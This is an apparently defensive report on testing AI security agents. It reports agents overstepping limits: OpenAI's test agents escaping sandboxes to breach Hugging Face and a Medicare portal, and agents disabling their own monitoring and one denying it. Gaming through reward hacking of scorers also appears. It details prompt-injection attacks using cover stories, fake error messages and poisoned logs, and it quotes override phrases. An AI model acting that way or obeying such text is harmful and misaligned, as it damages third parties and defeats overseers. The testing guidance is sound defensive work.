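Most of these models are old by late-2026 standards. The newest in Canale's November study is a version of Gemini 4, run at a low reasoning setting. Fixed commands planted in the evidence didn't make the model close any cases.

Canale then used a second AI model as an adaptive attacker. It wrote a text, saw only the triage model's verdict, and tried again. The texts that worked gave an innocent explanation for the activity and contained no instructions. One described the misuse of an emergency privilege as routine maintenance. These texts worked even though Canale had told the triage model to treat every field as untrusted data.

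After one attempt by the attacker, Flash-Lite closed 22% of the cases it had previously caught, and within eight attempts it closed 56%. Gemini 4 caught 24 of its 28 cases in the clean run, which had no planted text. When the attacker added cover stories, Gemini 4 closed four of those 24 cases (17%), all on the first attempt, and three more rounds of feedback led it to close no others. With only 24 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 37%. Including the four cases it closed in the clean run, Gemini 4 missed 8 of 28.

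Cover stories also carry a risk for the attacker, because most attempts made the triage model call the case malicious (81% for Gemini 4 and 85% for Flash-Lite). An intruder who gets only one try may do better by not writing a cover story.

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models that judge whether a file is malware. They added text to malicious Windows programs to present each one as part of a legitimate security product, without changing what the program did. Security products often watch keystrokes and capture screens, so the text gave an innocent reason for the suspicious features.

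Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified 35 of the original files as malicious. With the cover story added, it classified 30 of those as harmless, but blunt override commands in the same place changed none of its verdicts to harmless. The story worked less well on Linux malware, where Gemini classified 16 of 40 files as harmless. Most of that malware resembled software for hijacking small internet-connected devices. A tester should therefore write a cover story that suits each attack, because a generic one may make the agent look safer than it is.

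Neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 rated any of the 35 Windows files harmless, so both passed by the narrowest definition of suppression. But GPT-5.5 Pro rated 71% of the files below "malicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 43%, usually rating them "suspicious". Both also reported lower confidence in some verdicts that stayed the same. In a busy security operations center, a lower rating can delay an investigation by hours.

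Those two percentages probably overstate the effect of the cover story. Choi and colleagues selected the 35 files based on how Gemini rated them without the cover story. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 may have rated some of the files below "malicious" even without it, so each model needs its own baseline run.

### Malware that targets AI analysts

Attackers have started to put text aimed at AI analysts into real malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, named Skynet by its author, that someone uploaded to a public malware database in June 2025. It contained text telling the AI to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. The text failed on both OpenAI models that Check Point Research tested, o3 and GPT-4.1. The program looked like an unfinished prototype, and nobody knows whether its author expected the text to work.

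A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a more elaborate attempt. Gaslight is Mac malware that steals passwords and browser data and lets its operator run commands. SentinelLABS linked it with high confidence to North Korean activity. The malware contains 38 false system messages, formatted to look like they come from the software that runs an AI analyst. They report expired credentials, full disks, memory failures, repeated errors and security flaws.

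After examining the file without running it, SentinelLABS concluded that the messages were meant to make an AI agent abandon, shorten or refuse its analysis. It didn't report testing the messages on any AI agent or finding a victim whose agent the messages had fooled. Conventional scanners on the malware database VirusTotal had failed to detect the file, but that isn't evidence that the messages work, because they target language models.

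*North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states as fact that the malware's messages made AI tools misinterpret or abort their analysis. SentinelLABS's report supports only the claim that someone built the malware to do this.

Testers can still use Gaslight's method by planting false error messages, seeing whether the agent stops early, and then following the case to find out whether anyone looks at it. An agent that gives up hasn't called the file harmless, so whether the attack succeeds depends on what happens next. The false messages only waste some time if the SOC sends every unfinished analysis to a person, but if unfinished cases time out and close, the attacker gets the same result as if the agent had labeled the file harmless.

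### From one alert to a whole intrusion

An intrusion often sets off several alerts, and an analyst may need only one of them to discover it. Suppose there are five alerts, the attacker manages to plant text in all of them, and the agent judges each one separately. Suppose also that the text suppresses each alert with probability 0.68, the rate for false authority in Pandey and Bhujang's undefended classification test. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that all five disappear is:

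0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15

The attacker would suppress all five alerts, hiding the whole intrusion, about 15% of the time. At the 33% rate with fixed outputs, this would happen only about 0.4% of the time. Both figures assume that each alert is suppressed independently of the others. That is often a poor assumption, so a high suppression rate may be less tolerable than these figures suggest.

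It fails completely if the agent combines the five alerts into one summary for the analyst, because the attacker then has to corrupt only that summary instead of succeeding five times. Forged structure corrupted 96% of undefended summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's test, but those summaries each covered a single log, so the rate for a combined summary could differ.

Separate judgments can also fail together, because the same model reads all five alerts under the same instructions and the attacker may use the same false claim in each. Suppose the claim fits half of all intrusions well, suppressing each alert with probability 0.96, and fits the other half badly, suppressing each with probability 0.40. The average probability is still 0.68, but all five alerts are suppressed in 82% of the first group and 1% of the second, or about 41% of intrusions overall. If a claim always suppressed either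 all five alerts or none, the figure would be 68%.

Other dependencies help the defender. If the agent considers alerts together, planted text that makes it suspicious of one may lead it to examine the rest more closely. The attacker may also be unable to write to some of the alerts. Canale tested this with a fuller detection system, in which an attack could raise alerts on several linked accounts and machines, and fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts. The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks and got Gemini 4 to close an alert in two of them. Both attacks stayed visible because each had another alert that the attacker couldn't reach.

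For this reason, Canale counts lost attacks separately from closed alerts. A tester can do the same by replaying whole intrusions and counting those that leave no alert for an analyst to see. A clean run, with no planted text, is essential here too. In Canale's first three simulated companies, none of the 25 attacks that depended on Gemini 4's verdict were lost. In three new companies, 4 of 23 were lost even without planted text.

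## Testing whether attackers can make the agent cause damage

Testing whether attackers can make the agent cause damage requires different tests from testing whether they can hide from it, because an agent that correctly reports an attack can still make a harmful "repair" in response. An attacker may need the agent to take only one harmful action, whereas an intruder who wants to stay hidden must conceal the whole intrusion. Any agent that can change settings or run programs needs to be tested for whether attackers can make it cause damage, and so does one that only recommends such steps to a person.

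### Running the test

The tester needs a disposable copy of the system, with the same software but invented data, passwords that open nothing real and no connection to the live network. In the copy, the agent should have all the permissions it has at work, or the test will miss some of the damage it could do. The steps are:

1. Choose a pair from the map, such as web logs and running a script, and name a forbidden outcome.
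2. Write text that might lead the agent to that outcome, and deliver it by a route an outsider could use.
3. Start the agent the way it normally starts, for example with an alert or an analyst's request.
4. Record every command the agent runs and every change to the system, along with the agent's report.
5. Rebuild the copy and repeat, including some runs with no planted text.

The forbidden outcome should be specific enough that two reviewers would agree on whether it happened. "The agent weakens security" is too vague, but "the server runs a program from outside the approved list" and "the company's domain points to an address the company doesn't own" would both work.

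Testers need a record of the agent's actions from a source outside the agent, such as the operating system's log of which programs started. The agent's report may leave out the harmful step or present it as a successful repair. The agent may also recommend a harmful step but fail to carry it out, and a tester who read only the report would wrongly count that as damage.

The tester can replace the attacker's program with a harmless one that only records that it ran. But an agent that inspects the replacement may be right to find nothing dangerous in it, so the agent should fail the test if it runs any unapproved program, harmful or not.

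A tester should also note how far each attempt got, because failed attacks can fail for very different reasons:

| How far the attempt got | What the tester learns |
|---|---|
| The text never reached the agent | Delivery failed, and the agent's judgment is still untested |
| The agent read the text but ignored or reported it | The agent resisted this wording |
| The agent recommended the forbidden action | Safety depends on whoever reviews the recommendation |
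| The agent tried the action, but something blocked it | The permissions or sandbox worked, but the agent's judgment didn't |
| The forbidden outcome happened | The attack succeeded |

### How a false diagnosis becomes a harmful repair

Pasquini and colleagues ran a similar test on IT repair agents. They used errors on a public website both to plant their text and to start the agent. The text gave a plausible but false explanation of the errors and proposed a repair that fitted it.

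In one run, the agent checked several system health metrics and then opened the web server's logs, where it found the errors and a ready-made diagnosis blaming an outdated web server. The agent accepted the diagnosis and proposed the attacker's repair, installing an "upgrade" from a source the attacker had chosen. An engineer would have had good reason to be suspicious, because the advice appeared in a field meant for a username.

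The attacker plants text that suggests an easy way for the agent to finish its task, without ever telling it to abandon that task. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking is the tendency of AI systems to find shortcuts that satisfy an objective without doing what the designers wanted, and here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

The researchers tested whether attackers could make the agent do any of three forbidden things: add a hostile source of software, replace a program with an older version that has known flaws, or weaken a security setting, for example by turning off encryption for the system's internal health checks. They tried each one on three demonstration applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service), with two agent designs (ReAct and Flash) and two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1). They ran each of the 36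 configurations five times on fresh virtual machines, for a total of 180 trials.

The attack succeeded in about 90% of trials:

| What varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Older version 93%, hostile software source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The paper's count of failed runs doesn't quite match these rates. It lists 2 failures for the social network, 5 for the shop and 13 for the hotel service. With 60 trials per application, that gives a success rate of 89% overall and 78% for the hotel service, compared with the 82% in the text. The rates by model, by agent design and by repair each add up to 162 successes, which would mean 11 failures for the hotel service instead of 13. The two-run discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

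The researchers counted an attack as a success when an AI judge found that the agent's final repair matched the one the attacker wanted. They checked 20 of these judgments by hand and found no mistakes. The 90% success rate therefore measures how often agents adopted the harmful repair, not how often machines were damaged. Damage would also depend on whether a person or another program applied the repair.

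A person might well approve a harmful repair that an agent proposes. The agents often added true details that the attacker's text hadn't included, such as the exact version of the web server. These details make a false diagnosis look like the result of a careful investigation. An organization that relies on human approval should show its approvers a mix of these misleading reports and sound ones, and count how many harmful repairs they approve.

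The attack's success varied between applications mostly because of how the attacker's text reached the agent. In the hotel service, outsiders' text entered the telemetry only in page addresses, which replace spaces and many symbols with codes. The attacker's message therefore arrived garbled, and the agent often ignored it. An agent that resists an attack for this reason may become vulnerable if the logging format changes. An attack can also succeed when little of its text gets through. In the online shop, only 5.5% of the attack's requests left text in the telemetry, but the attack succeeded 92% of the time.

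### Why standard attack texts can give a false pass

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten ordinary prompt injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions or to play a character without ethical limits. They ran each one three times against the configuration that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. The agent identified the injection as malicious in about 54% of the runs and ignored it in most of the others.

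About 30 failures are still compatible with a true success rate of about 10%. But the difference from the tailored texts is large, and a tester who had used only well-known injections would have judged this agent safe. Two injection detectors, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, missed all of the tailored texts, and a third, DataSentinel, caught only 15%.

The attack also worked on agents that ran on a schedule instead of in response to an alert, so the attacker only had to leave errors where the agent would look. It succeeded in 11 of 15 runs against the Flash design with GPT-4.1, the more resistant model.

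The 90% figure is a poor estimate for an agent built on a current model, because these models are old and the newer one was harder to fool. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The applications also had no real fault, so the agent had little to weigh against the attacker's explanation. A tester should include runs with a real fault, so that the agent has a true explanation to find.

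### Coding agents that ran the program they were checking

A July 2026 experiment called Friendly Fire used newer models. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, tested two coding agents on a common defensive task, checking someone else's software for security problems. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 in "auto mode", and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5 in "auto-review" mode. In both modes, an AI classifier approves commands it judges safe, and the agent asks a person only about the rest.

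The researchers copied geopy, a software library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files. In their copy, the introductory notes recommended a script for security checks. The script mentioned several well-known checking tools, but it also started a hostile program. The researchers put harmless source code beside the program so that the program would seem to have been built from it.

The researchers then asked each agent to test the library's security. The agents read the notes, inspected the script and the program, decided that both were safe, and ran them without asking for approval. A stranger who had added files to a public library could therefore run code remotely on the reviewer's machine. The researchers stopped there and didn't try to spread the attack further.

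The researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 wrote that the added files weren't part of the official library, and Opus 4.8 wrote that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. A tester who scored only the agent's comments might have counted these runs as partial successes for the defense.

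A more obvious attack was also less successful. The AI Now Institute describes a real case in which the maintainer of a software testing tool added an instruction for AI agents to delete the tests and code that used the tool. Claude Code detected and stopped the attack, but some other agents did not.

AI Now's researchers published no success rate and wrote only that they had repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", so their experiment shows that the attack can work on these models but not how often it does. According to The Hacker News, the agents ran directly on the host machine with no sandbox, users had to turn on both modes themselves, and nobody had reported real attackers using the method.

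The researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI, although the finding fell outside both companies' disclosure policies. Neither had responded to a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*, and The Hacker News reported that no patch was pending. Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code by late August, according to Willison (2026).

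Anthropic did respond that month to a related finding by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had hijacked Claude Code in auto mode through a chain of steps that each looked harmless. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page* gives Rehberger's paraphrase of the reply, which was that auto mode is a convenience with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". An organization that uses auto mode should test it on the assumption that the classifier can miss attacks.

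Rehberger's result also shows how much test results depend on who writes the attacks. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, compares it with an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned for the same model, Opus 5. The evaluators ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and recorded no successes. Rehberger's attacks worked in three or four runs out of five. The samples are small, but the results don't contradict each other, because Rehberger wrote an attack that was not among the 72 the evaluators tested.

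### Blocked requests and fake error reports

Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, has demonstrated similar attacks through the tools engineers use to monitor their systems. It designed the attacks and profits from concern about them, so its success rates are best read as estimates of what a well-prepared attacker can achieve under favorable conditions.

The first attack, Agentjacking, dates from June 2026 and uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Websites that use Sentry have to include a key that lets visitors' browsers submit reports, so anyone can find the key and submit a false report. Tenet's false report contained a recommended "resolution" in the same format as Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent read the report and ran the recommended command with the developer's permissions.

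The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack had an 85% success rate in controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the command even when Tenet had instructed them to ignore untrusted data. Outside the laboratory, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, AI agents at more than 100 organizations ran a harmless program that Tenet had prepared to confirm the flaw. Tenet found 2,388 organizations with exposed keys, but that total can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because some of those organizations may not let an agent read their error reports. CPO Magazine says it is unclear whether real attackers have used the technique.

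Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3. Sentry acknowledged it but called a fix at the root "technically not defensible" and added a filter for the specific text in Tenet's demonstration. A tester who repeats a published attack after such a fix may therefore be reassured by a result that applies only to the published wording.

The second attack, GhostJacking, followed in August at the DEF CON security conference. In one version, the attacker sends a request containing text disguised as a finding from a security scanner. Cloudflare's firewall blocks the request but logs it, including the text. An analyst later asks an AI agent to review the event. The agent tries to fix the supposed problem by changing the company's DNS records, which redirects the company's web and email traffic to the attacker.

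According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reported the issue as resolved. An organization that tracked only resolved cases would count this case as a success. The forbidden outcome is easy to check without relying on the agent's report, since anyone can look up where a domain points.

The attack worked in nine of ten attempts on Claude Code. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* identifies the model as Sonnet 4.6. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Tenet also found at least 48 organizations with a Cloudflare setup that might be vulnerable to the attack. The attack requires an agent that can both read the firewall's log and change DNS records, so an organization can tell from its map whether this test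 applies.

In another version, which used the monitoring service Datadog, a fake diagnostic alert led Claude Code to run a program that stole cloud passwords. A further version used Sentry again, but with two agents. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read the false report and presented the attacker's suggested fix as its own conclusion, and a coding agent that trusted Seer carried it out. Testing the coding agent alone, using only raw error reports, would miss this attack.

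Tenet told SC Media that it had reported everything to the three companies and they had fixed what they could before the talk. But Tenet described the shared weakness as a "design reality" that the platforms can't fix themselves, which leaves much of the testing to the organizations that connect agents to the platforms.

### Servers that attack the agent examining them

A security agent may also contact an attacker's machine directly. In the invoice case, an agent might visit the unfamiliar server to find out what it does, and would then read whatever the server's owner had put there.

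Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested whether an attacker could use a web server to take over an agent built with CAI, a framework for agents that probe systems for weaknesses. They set up a server with a page that claimed to contain a vulnerability and included a disguised command. Although the server's reply was labeled as data, the agent took the command for evidence, decoded it and prepared to run it. The researchers stopped the agent before it ran the command, which would have given the server's owner control of the agent's machine.

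The tests covered 14 variants, with ten attempts each. Of the 140 attempts, 128 succeeded (91.4%), taking about 20 seconds on average. The paper also reports a 100% success rate because every variant worked at least once. The 91.4% figure describes a single attempt, while the 100% figure is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying could expect.

After the researchers added several layers of protection, all 140 attempts failed. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mayoral-Vilches's company develops CAI and the protections included filters for patterns found in these same attacks. A fair test would use new attacks written by someone who didn't design the filters. The study is also more than a year old and tested only one framework.

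Some of the text planted for CAI's agents was fairly blunt, with a heading addressed to the system and an instruction to run a command. It worked, although similarly blunt text failed against the agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that CAI's agents look for vulnerabilities and exploit them, so an instruction to run an exploit fitted their task, just as a software upgrade fitted the task of an agent repairing a website. Testers can design attacks around the agent's task by considering what it would expect to find and what it would normally do next.

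### One success is enough

Pasquini and colleagues point out that an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an agent takes the harmful action in 12% of attempts. The chance that it resists ten in a row is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 72% of the time. For an intruder who wants to hide, the chance of suppressing all *n* alerts is *p*ⁿ, which shrinks as the number of alerts grows:

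| Attempts or alerts | Chance of causing damage at least once | Chance of hiding every alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 47% | About 1 in 40,000 |
| 10 | 72% | Less than 1 in a billion |

The same 12% could therefore be tolerable in a suppression test but unacceptable in a test of harmful actions, so an organization should set a separate pass mark for each.

Attack attempts are rarely independent. If a text always works on 12% of agents and never works on the rest, an attacker who sends it ten times to one agent still has only a 12% chance of causing damage. Shared weaknesses therefore make repetition less useful, although they help attackers who want to avoid detection.

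When an attack fails, the attacker can change the text. Tenet had one AI agent write attacks against another, and each refusal revealed more about what wording the target would accept, until the target ran the attack. Canale's adaptive attacker also learned from the target's answers. An outsider may not see the agent's response, but an attacker who can obtain the same model can practice on a private copy. Testers should therefore allow some time to rewrite failed attacks, and report those results separately from the results for fixed texts.

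Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. Suppose each attempt causes damage 12% of the time, leads the SOC to block the attacker 50% of the time, and otherwise goes unnoticed. The attacker's chance of causing damage before being blocked is then:

0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.50) ≈ 19%

That is far below 72%, and it stays at 19% however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. But this protection works only if someone acts on the agent's warning and the attacker can't return from another address. The test should record whether each failed attempt produces a warning that reaches a person.

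An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If it resists 100 independent attempts, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true success rate of attacks is below 3%. But at a rate of 3%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same holds for any number of attempts, so a tester who makes only as many attempts as an attacker will can't be confident that the attacker will fail.

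## Checking for harm that no attacker caused

An agent that resists every attack can still do damage on its own. It may misread ordinary evidence or break the rules to finish a task. Tests with planted text can miss both problems because the tester watches for the outcome the attacker wants.

### Ordinary errors

Some mistakes are costly enough that a tester should look for each of them separately:

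| Mistake | Example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | The agent's report cites a login that isn't in any log | Look up every record the report cites |
| Healthy machine isolated | The agent cuts off a payroll server during a routine backup | Include harmless activity that looks unusual |
| Faulty patch | The patch stops the known attack but not a slight variation | Repeat the attack with variations, then run the software's normal tests |
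| Destructive repair | The agent deletes evidence to free space on a full disk | Compare the whole system before and after |

In Canale's clean runs, Gemini 4 missed 4 of the 28 attacks it triaged, or 14%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 33%. An organization still needs to measure the rate on its own alerts.

A single accuracy figure can hide serious errors. Suppose a SOC receives 3,000 alerts a day, of which 30 are real attacks. An agent that misses 14% of the real attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless alerts classifies about 98% of alerts correctly. But each day it misses about four attacks and flags about 59 harmless alerts along with 26 real ones. If it isolates a machine whenever it flags an alert, more than two-thirds of the machines it isolates are healthy.

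Evaluations should also count patches that leave the flaw open separately from patches that break something else. The CrowdStrike outage, which began with a routine update, shows how expensive such breakage can be.

A defensive agent can also fail by refusing to work. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, encountered this problem in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first sent its attack logs to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on the company's own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. Testers can find this problem early by including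 realistic attack material in the ordinary test cases.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

When Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, it didn't know that the intruders were AI agents OpenAI was testing. No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. An agent proves success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

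The behavior started in training, two months before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that received a spreadsheet task on May 8 that depended on online files, though the agent had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get around its network restrictions, but failed. On May 12, another agent that needed a missing file left a note on an internal service, asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the service and added notes, turning it into an improvised message board. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet.

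Repairs in early July wiped the message board, but agents built a new one on July 8, soon after the tests resumed. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into the live systems that serve Hugging Face's users. They went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets. They obtained passwords and other credentials, accessed some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository, but the change never reached a released product. Hugging Face found no evidence that they tampered with the public models, datasets or apps on its platform.

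Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. These counts are approximate because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

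OpenAI had several earlier warnings:

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage didn't learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool detected unusual scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
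| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashed the service that supplied software packages, and responders found signs of a break-in | Staff took the service offline and fixed known flaws, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

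The outage is an example of ordinary operational damage. Agents overloaded a shared service, which stopped the cybersecurity tests until July 7. But OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a security flaw in that service, and the agents still tended to look for ways around their restrictions.

The two companies drew different lessons from the intrusion. Hugging Face concluded that AI-driven attacks are no longer theoretical and that defenders need AI to keep up. It had used AI triage to spot the intrusion, and AI agents then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This was a success for defensive AI, but one case isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

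OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed both the models' behavior and its own safeguards. The company often monitors its models' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, but it wasn't doing so in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may benefit from hindsight, because the company improved its monitoring methods while studying this incident.

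### The delay after the Medicare breach

OpenAI's agents had broken into another organization's system before they reached Hugging Face. On June 18, an agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent's model was in training, was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to public products.

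Coker reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) that the Australian government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

OpenAI didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about the breach until September 10, 84 days after it happened. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's account, OpenAI didn't notice the breach for about two months. It found the breach in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident led it to review earlier training. It then waited almost four more weeks to tell the agency because it wanted to finish investigating first. OpenAI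 later said that it should have shared its early findings.

The warning was an email to a public inbox. Services Australia read it the next day, told the country's cybersecurity authorities on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response.

Two more cases involved OpenAI's agents. Townsend's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) reports that agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a German wiki over three months and evaded its moderation. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one had later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

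### How far these cases apply to defensive agents

None of the agents that broke into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal was working as a defender. The Hugging Face agents were taking a test that required them to attack software. Their safeguards had been reduced, and in many cases they had far more time to reason than OpenAI's customers can buy. The main model was experimental, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent. A company that buys a defensive agent probably won't reproduce any of these conditions exactly.

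The more ordinary cases come from a simulation. In March 2026, the security company Irregular published an experiment in which it built a fictional company's network and gave AI agents routine office work, such as researching documents and maintaining backups. The agents ran on publicly available commercial models, and their instructions didn't mention security. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* reports that the agents nevertheless took offensive actions in some runs. It names four conditions that seem to contribute:

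- **Broad tools:** the agent can run any code or command it likes.
- **Insistent instructions:** the agent's instructions describe the task as urgent or demand success.
- **Obstacles:** the agent meets an error such as "access denied".
- **Agents urging each other on:** one agent keeps demanding results from another that is stuck.

A SOC could easily create all four conditions. Its agent may need to run scripts, its instructions may describe every incident as urgent, and some servers will refuse its requests. If one agent coordinates the investigation and another carries it out, the first may keep requesting an answer that the second can't get. Defensive agents also need knowledge of how attacks work, which could help them carry one out.

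These similarities are a good reason to test for unprompted harm, but an organization can't use them to estimate how often it will happen. Irregular designed its scenarios to find out whether the behavior could happen at all. At OpenAI, the share of agents that joined the attack depended on unusual models and tasks, and on a message board through which the behavior spread between agents.

Normal safeguards also make a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the standard instructions and software from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce that rate to less than one percent of its original level. The remaining risk depends on the original rate. If that were 20%, for example, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2%, or one run in 500, which could still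 be too many for a busy agent with powerful permissions.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the novelty was the agents' speed and autonomy. Their methods were less unusual, so an organization can look for many of the same signs it would look for in a human intruder, but it will have less time to respond.

### Persistence, bad tasks or misaligned goals

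Researchers have several explanations for why an agent might do harm without an attacker, and each suggests a different remedy. One is that people gave the agent a badly specified task. METR thinks that agents on the message board had usually received a task that was impossible to complete as intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

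Another explanation is over-persistence, in which the agent keeps trying when it should stop. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed the agents, the more likely they were to use the message board. Many also kept going after they had the correct flag. They had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face couldn't have improved their scores.

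Bad tasks and persistence help explain when the agents misbehaved, but they explain less about why the agents chose to break into another company. Unclear rules can't fully explain that choice, because some agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One agent hesitated until another posted "GO" on the message board, then treated the post as authorization. Others refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

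The third explanation is that the agents had misaligned goals. OpenAI wanted to measure their ability to exploit software, but many agents tried to get a passing score by any available means. OpenAI and METR both describe agents trying to cheat on a test, but OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions, while METR thinks the main purpose of the Hugging Face attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

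Training may have taught the agents to do this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that similar behavior became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

The evidence doesn't suggest that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. OpenAI found many attempts to deceive automated scorers but little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Ordinary instructions and safeguards also had a large effect on the agents' behavior, which suggests that it depended heavily on the situation.

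The explanations are compatible, and the incident probably involved all of them. Training seems to have rewarded the models for getting a passing score by improper means, and impossible tasks and long runs then gave them more reason and more time to do so. An organization that finds similar behavior in its own agent can change one condition at a time:

| Change to the test | What it suggests if the harmful actions stop |
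|---|---|
| Make the task possible | The original task was the trigger |
| State clearly which systems are off limits | The instructions were unclear |
| Shorten the run, or tell the agent that reporting failure is acceptable | The agent was too persistent |

If the harmful actions continue after all three changes, misaligned goals become a more likely explanation. If the actions stop, misaligned goals don't become less likely, because an agent that behaves well in a test may be responding to signs that someone is scoring it. The ExploitGym agents reasoned about their scorer at length.

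### Running the checks

The first check is to run the agent with no attacker present. The tester gives it a normal mix of real alerts, harmless alerts and repairs, in the same kind of disposable copy as the damage tests. Some runs should last as long as the agent's longest real investigations, since the behavior at OpenAI became more common as agents did more reasoning. The tester counts ordinary mistakes and broken rules separately. If the agent breaks no rules in 300 independent runs, the tester can be about 95% confident that it would break them in fewer than 1% of runs on similar tasks.

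The second check uses tasks that the agent can't complete within the rules. For example, the tester could ask it to:

- identify who used a laptop when the relevant logs no longer exist
- repair a server that it has no permission to change
- fix a flaw without interrupting a service, when the only available fix requires a restart

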